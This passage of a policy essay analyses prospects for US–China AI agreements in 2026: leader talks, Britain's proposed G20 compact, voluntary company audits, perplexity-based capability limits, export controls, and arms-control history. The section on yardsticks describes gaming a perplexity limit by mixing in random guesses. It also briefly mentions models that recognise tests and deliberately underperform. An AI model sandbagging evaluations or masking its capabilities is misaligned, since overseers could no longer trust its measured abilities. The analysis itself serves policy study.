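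The Chinese account of the talks, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The statement about human control is Xi's position, not an agreement between the two leaders. Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

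The most specific promise comes from a television interview the next day, in which Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

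Bessent's own words leave the rule unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

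A joint text would have made the promise common knowledge. Both governments recorded the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons in their own accounts of that meeting, so each knows what the other thinks it agreed to. Without a text, two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them had broken its word. The temptation to break the promise is also greater than with nuclear weapons, because a human decision takes time and some battles may leave very little. And since the countries wouldn't share any data, neither could easily tell whether a person had approved the other's attack.

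Each side has a written text for the incident channel agreed in September. The channel belongs in the second row of the table, but it works more like a crisis contact because it has no definition of an incident.

### Britain's compact and the testing institutes

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

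- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second aim amounts to incident notices and the third to common testing standards. Nobody could yet verify whether the other two had been met. The announcement gives no deadline for reporting an AI incident, whereas a bill before the British parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

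Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. A standard might achieve little at first. The institute itself said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If two countries ran the same tests, they could compare their models, but a model that passed might still be dangerous.

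Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". A broker could help where each side fears that the other's proposals are tricks. But Britain is a close American ally, so China may not trust a British institute with anything sensitive. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the effort needs both the United States and China, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes American support doubtful.

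The institute also belongs to an international network of government bodies that test AI. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to build it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and *The Selfish Moratorium* treats the network as evidence that governments take the danger more seriously. When the network first met that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tested Llama 3.1 together. Meta had released that model openly, so nobody had to reveal a secret. This was a sensible way to start, but it didn't show whether governments would share results from a model they wanted to protect. China was not a founding member, so the network began by building common standards among countries that mostly already trusted one another.

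### Promises that bind only companies

In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies accepted in December. By the end of that month, each company will form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Open Magazine's *Super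 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord could make an agreement with China easier, even though it places no obligations on China and gives it no data. The American government can't warn anyone about a danger that its own companies haven't noticed or reported, and it can't promise to keep their models below a limit if it doesn't know what they have built. Regular audits would help with both, provided the government saw the results. A Chinese official would learn much less from them, since each company hires its own auditor.

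### A limit needs a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could exceed a limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

A model predicts text by giving each possible next word a probability. Its perplexity is 2 if it always gives the correct word a probability of one half, and 10 if it always gives it one tenth. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a capability limit would set a perplexity that no company's model could go below without further safeguards.

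Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, but a limit on how low it can go would reward companies for making their models look worse than they are. Suppose the minimum is 3 and a company's model has a perplexity of 2. The company could mix the model's predictions with random guesses, so that each correct word got about half its former probability. Perplexity would rise to about 4, and the model would seem to comply. But it would still rank the words in the same order, and the company could remove the random guesses whenever it wanted to use the model. Someone with the weights could discover the trick, but companies are less willing to hand over the weights than anything else.

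Kocourek found that a lack of progress is difficult to prove. A very low perplexity is good evidence that a company has a capable model, since it is hard to predict unseen text well by accident, but a high perplexity is poor evidence that the company has held back from building one.

A company could also keep within the limit honestly and still build a much more capable model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to the proposal on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it better at them without improving its predictions of text. SALT I's limit on missile launchers had a similar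 weakness.

Companies could combine measures, such as scores on secret tests, the computing power used in training and the length of task a model can finish alone. A combination would be harder to game but would reveal more about their methods. Models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly would be a problem for every measure based on model behaviour.

Rival governments would find it even harder to agree on a yardstick, because each would favour the one that left its own models more room to improve. If American models were better at long tasks and Chinese models were cheaper to run, a limit on task length would restrict the United States first. Kaplan's figures were still a useful start, because outsiders can't judge whether a yardstick works until they see how real models score on it.

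### Who makes a country's promises?

This analysis has so far treated the United States as a single player, but the US government's promises depend on companies, agencies and elections. A draft order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing ceremony over concerns about a similar policy, then signed an order less than two weeks later. Under the final version, the government asks for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

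PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay to pressure from the industry, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. It also reports that Trump had abolished a previous safety review 17 months earlier. The United States has so adopted, dropped and partly restored the same policy within three years.

A rival will take such reversals into account. In the original repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of another round is above one third. Suppose that chance is 40 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a new government will abandon the agreement before the next round, whatever the other side has done. The chance of another round under the agreement is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is below one third, so cheating becomes the better choice. The rival may doubt that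 the agreement will last even if it fully trusts the president who signed it.

A treaty is harder to abandon, but in the United States it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of negotiation in 1988 as a two-level game, in which a leader needs terms that both the other government and people at home will accept. Strong opposition at home makes a deal less likely, but it can also help a leader get better terms, because the leader can credibly say the Senate would reject anything less.

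Agencies want different things too. AsiaOne reports that Bessent voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions and then played them down. Stan notes that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the companies' deadlines. An intelligence chief in that role could help the government take AI risks seriously, but intelligence agencies also have reasons to keep software flaws secret. A rival that receives no warning can't know whether the American government was unaware of a danger or one agency persuaded the others to stay silent.

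China's internal debates are harder to see. Chan thinks official dialogue matters partly because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage. That may make a promise from China's leadership more reliable, but it also means that outsiders have few signs of whether support is weakening. In a comment on *The Selfish Moratorium*, a reader argues that China mainly wants cheap AI throughout its economy and isn't racing to superintelligence. If so, China would lose less from a limit on the most capable models than American strategists assume. One comment is weak evidence, but an American government could test the idea with little effort by asking what China would accept.

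### Third countries and open models

If the United States and China agreed on a capability limit, other countries would keep learning from the models the two had already built, and some would eventually reach the limit. Any of them could then exceed it, so the agreement would need more members over time.

Each country that joins an agreement is another that might cheat. If each country is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 81 per cent for two countries, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten. The real chances might be higher, because countries would see that others were complying, or lower, because one violation could cause several more.

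Openly released models make outsiders matter sooner. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and its developer can't take it back. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores after DeepSeek released a new model in September, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have released their models' weights, so a country with no advanced AI industry may be able to get a model nearly as good as the best ones for free.

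A ban on releasing the most capable models openly would probably cost China more than the United States. Mladenovic and colleagues' model implies that developers who are behind gain the most from publishing, and open releases have helped Chinese companies win users abroad. China would therefore want something in return, perhaps access to better chips.

A limit between two countries can still be useful when others stay outside it. A country that can download a model may still lack the chips to train a better one, and it loses a source of new methods once the leaders stop. It might therefore take some years before many other countries could exceed the limit. The two countries can only rely on this delay if they know where the world's chips are, so their declarations of computing power would need to include chip exports to third countries.

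Open models also make the least demanding agreements more valuable. If someone used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, the attacker could be anywhere, and the American government might wrongly blame China. A crisis contact would let the Chinese government quickly deny responsibility and offer technical help. The denial could be false, but a government that has helped trace several earlier attacks is easier to believe.

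### When a leader prefers export controls

A government that is ahead may think it can protect itself better by slowing its rival. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

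The example from the RAND model, where winning is worth 10 and losing 2, shows when this reasoning works. An agreement that gave each country an even chance of being first would be worth 6 to each. If both race, the leader gets 2 + 8*P* − *c*, where *P* is its chance of winning and *c* is the loss from the added danger.

| Added danger (*c*) | Leader prefers a race if its chance of winning is above |
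|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |

If the danger is small, chip restrictions that raise the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 65 per cent are enough to make it refuse an agreement, but if the danger is large, it refuses only when it is almost certain of winning. The restrictions don't make the leader's own AI safer, so a government worried mainly about losing control of AI would gain little from them.

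The two countries could instead agree to slow down while keeping their present chances of winning. Both would do better than in a race because they would avoid *c*. But they would first have to agree on those chances. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, while the two countries' models appear almost level on benchmarks. Suppose the American government puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and the Chinese government puts its own at 45 per cent. With *c* = 1, the United States would want at least 7.4 from an agreement and China at least 4.6. These add up to 12, the total available to divide. If the danger were any smaller, no agreement could satisfy both. With *c* = 3, they would want only 5.4 and 2.6, so they could reach an agreement even if both were overconfident.

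Export controls have some advantages over an agreement. The United States can impose them without trusting China or admitting inspectors, and it can lift them later in return for concessions. They might also make a pause easier to monitor. In Gan's model, a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating.

Export controls could also make an agreement harder. Bessent said that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, more of the world's chips will come from factories that foreign inspectors know less about, and the offer of American chips will no longer persuade China to accept inspection. Export controls are therefore most useful to an agreement if the United States relaxes them in exchange for declarations before China can do without American chips.

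### Do weak agreements lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of small first steps argue that officials need to know one another before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urges Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Chan hopes the two governments can start with a "piecemeal solution" and add to it. Their best historical example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. Each agreement required little trust, and together they gave both countries experienced negotiators and tested procedures.

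The partial test ban is also the best example of the risk of a limited agreement. It ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had alarmed the public, and so removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. Both countries then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. Countries did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. An AI agreement could also reduce the pressure for broader limits if it dealt with the incidents voters notice but did not restrain the race to build more advanced systems. In November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Three years later, the two governments have not agreed on limits for any model.

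Neither history shows what would have happened otherwise. A complete test ban might have been impossible in 1963, when the two sides couldn't agree on the number of inspections. But delay is probably more harmful for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Waiting 33 years for a complete test ban didn't make underground explosions much harder to detect, whereas an AI pause becomes harder to monitor as computing power grows.

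A weak agreement also builds little trust if a government would keep it whatever its intentions. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is willing to show restraint. If China is willing, it will keep an easy promise each year with a probability of 95 per cent. If China is unwilling, it will still keep the promise with a probability of 90 per cent, because it gains nothing by breaking it. After a year in which China kept the promise, the United States should raise its estimate only to 41 per cent. It would take ten such years for the estimate to reach the 53 per cent needed for restraint in the RAND example with *c* = 3.

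A promise that an unwilling government would keep only half the time is much more informative, because one year of compliance would raise the estimate from 40 to 56 per cent. A promise to declare all computing power might be of this kind, since a government planning a secret advance would want to leave out some chips, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing. A crisis line is worth having because it can prevent an accidental war, but answering calls on it reveals very little about whether a government would keep to a pause.
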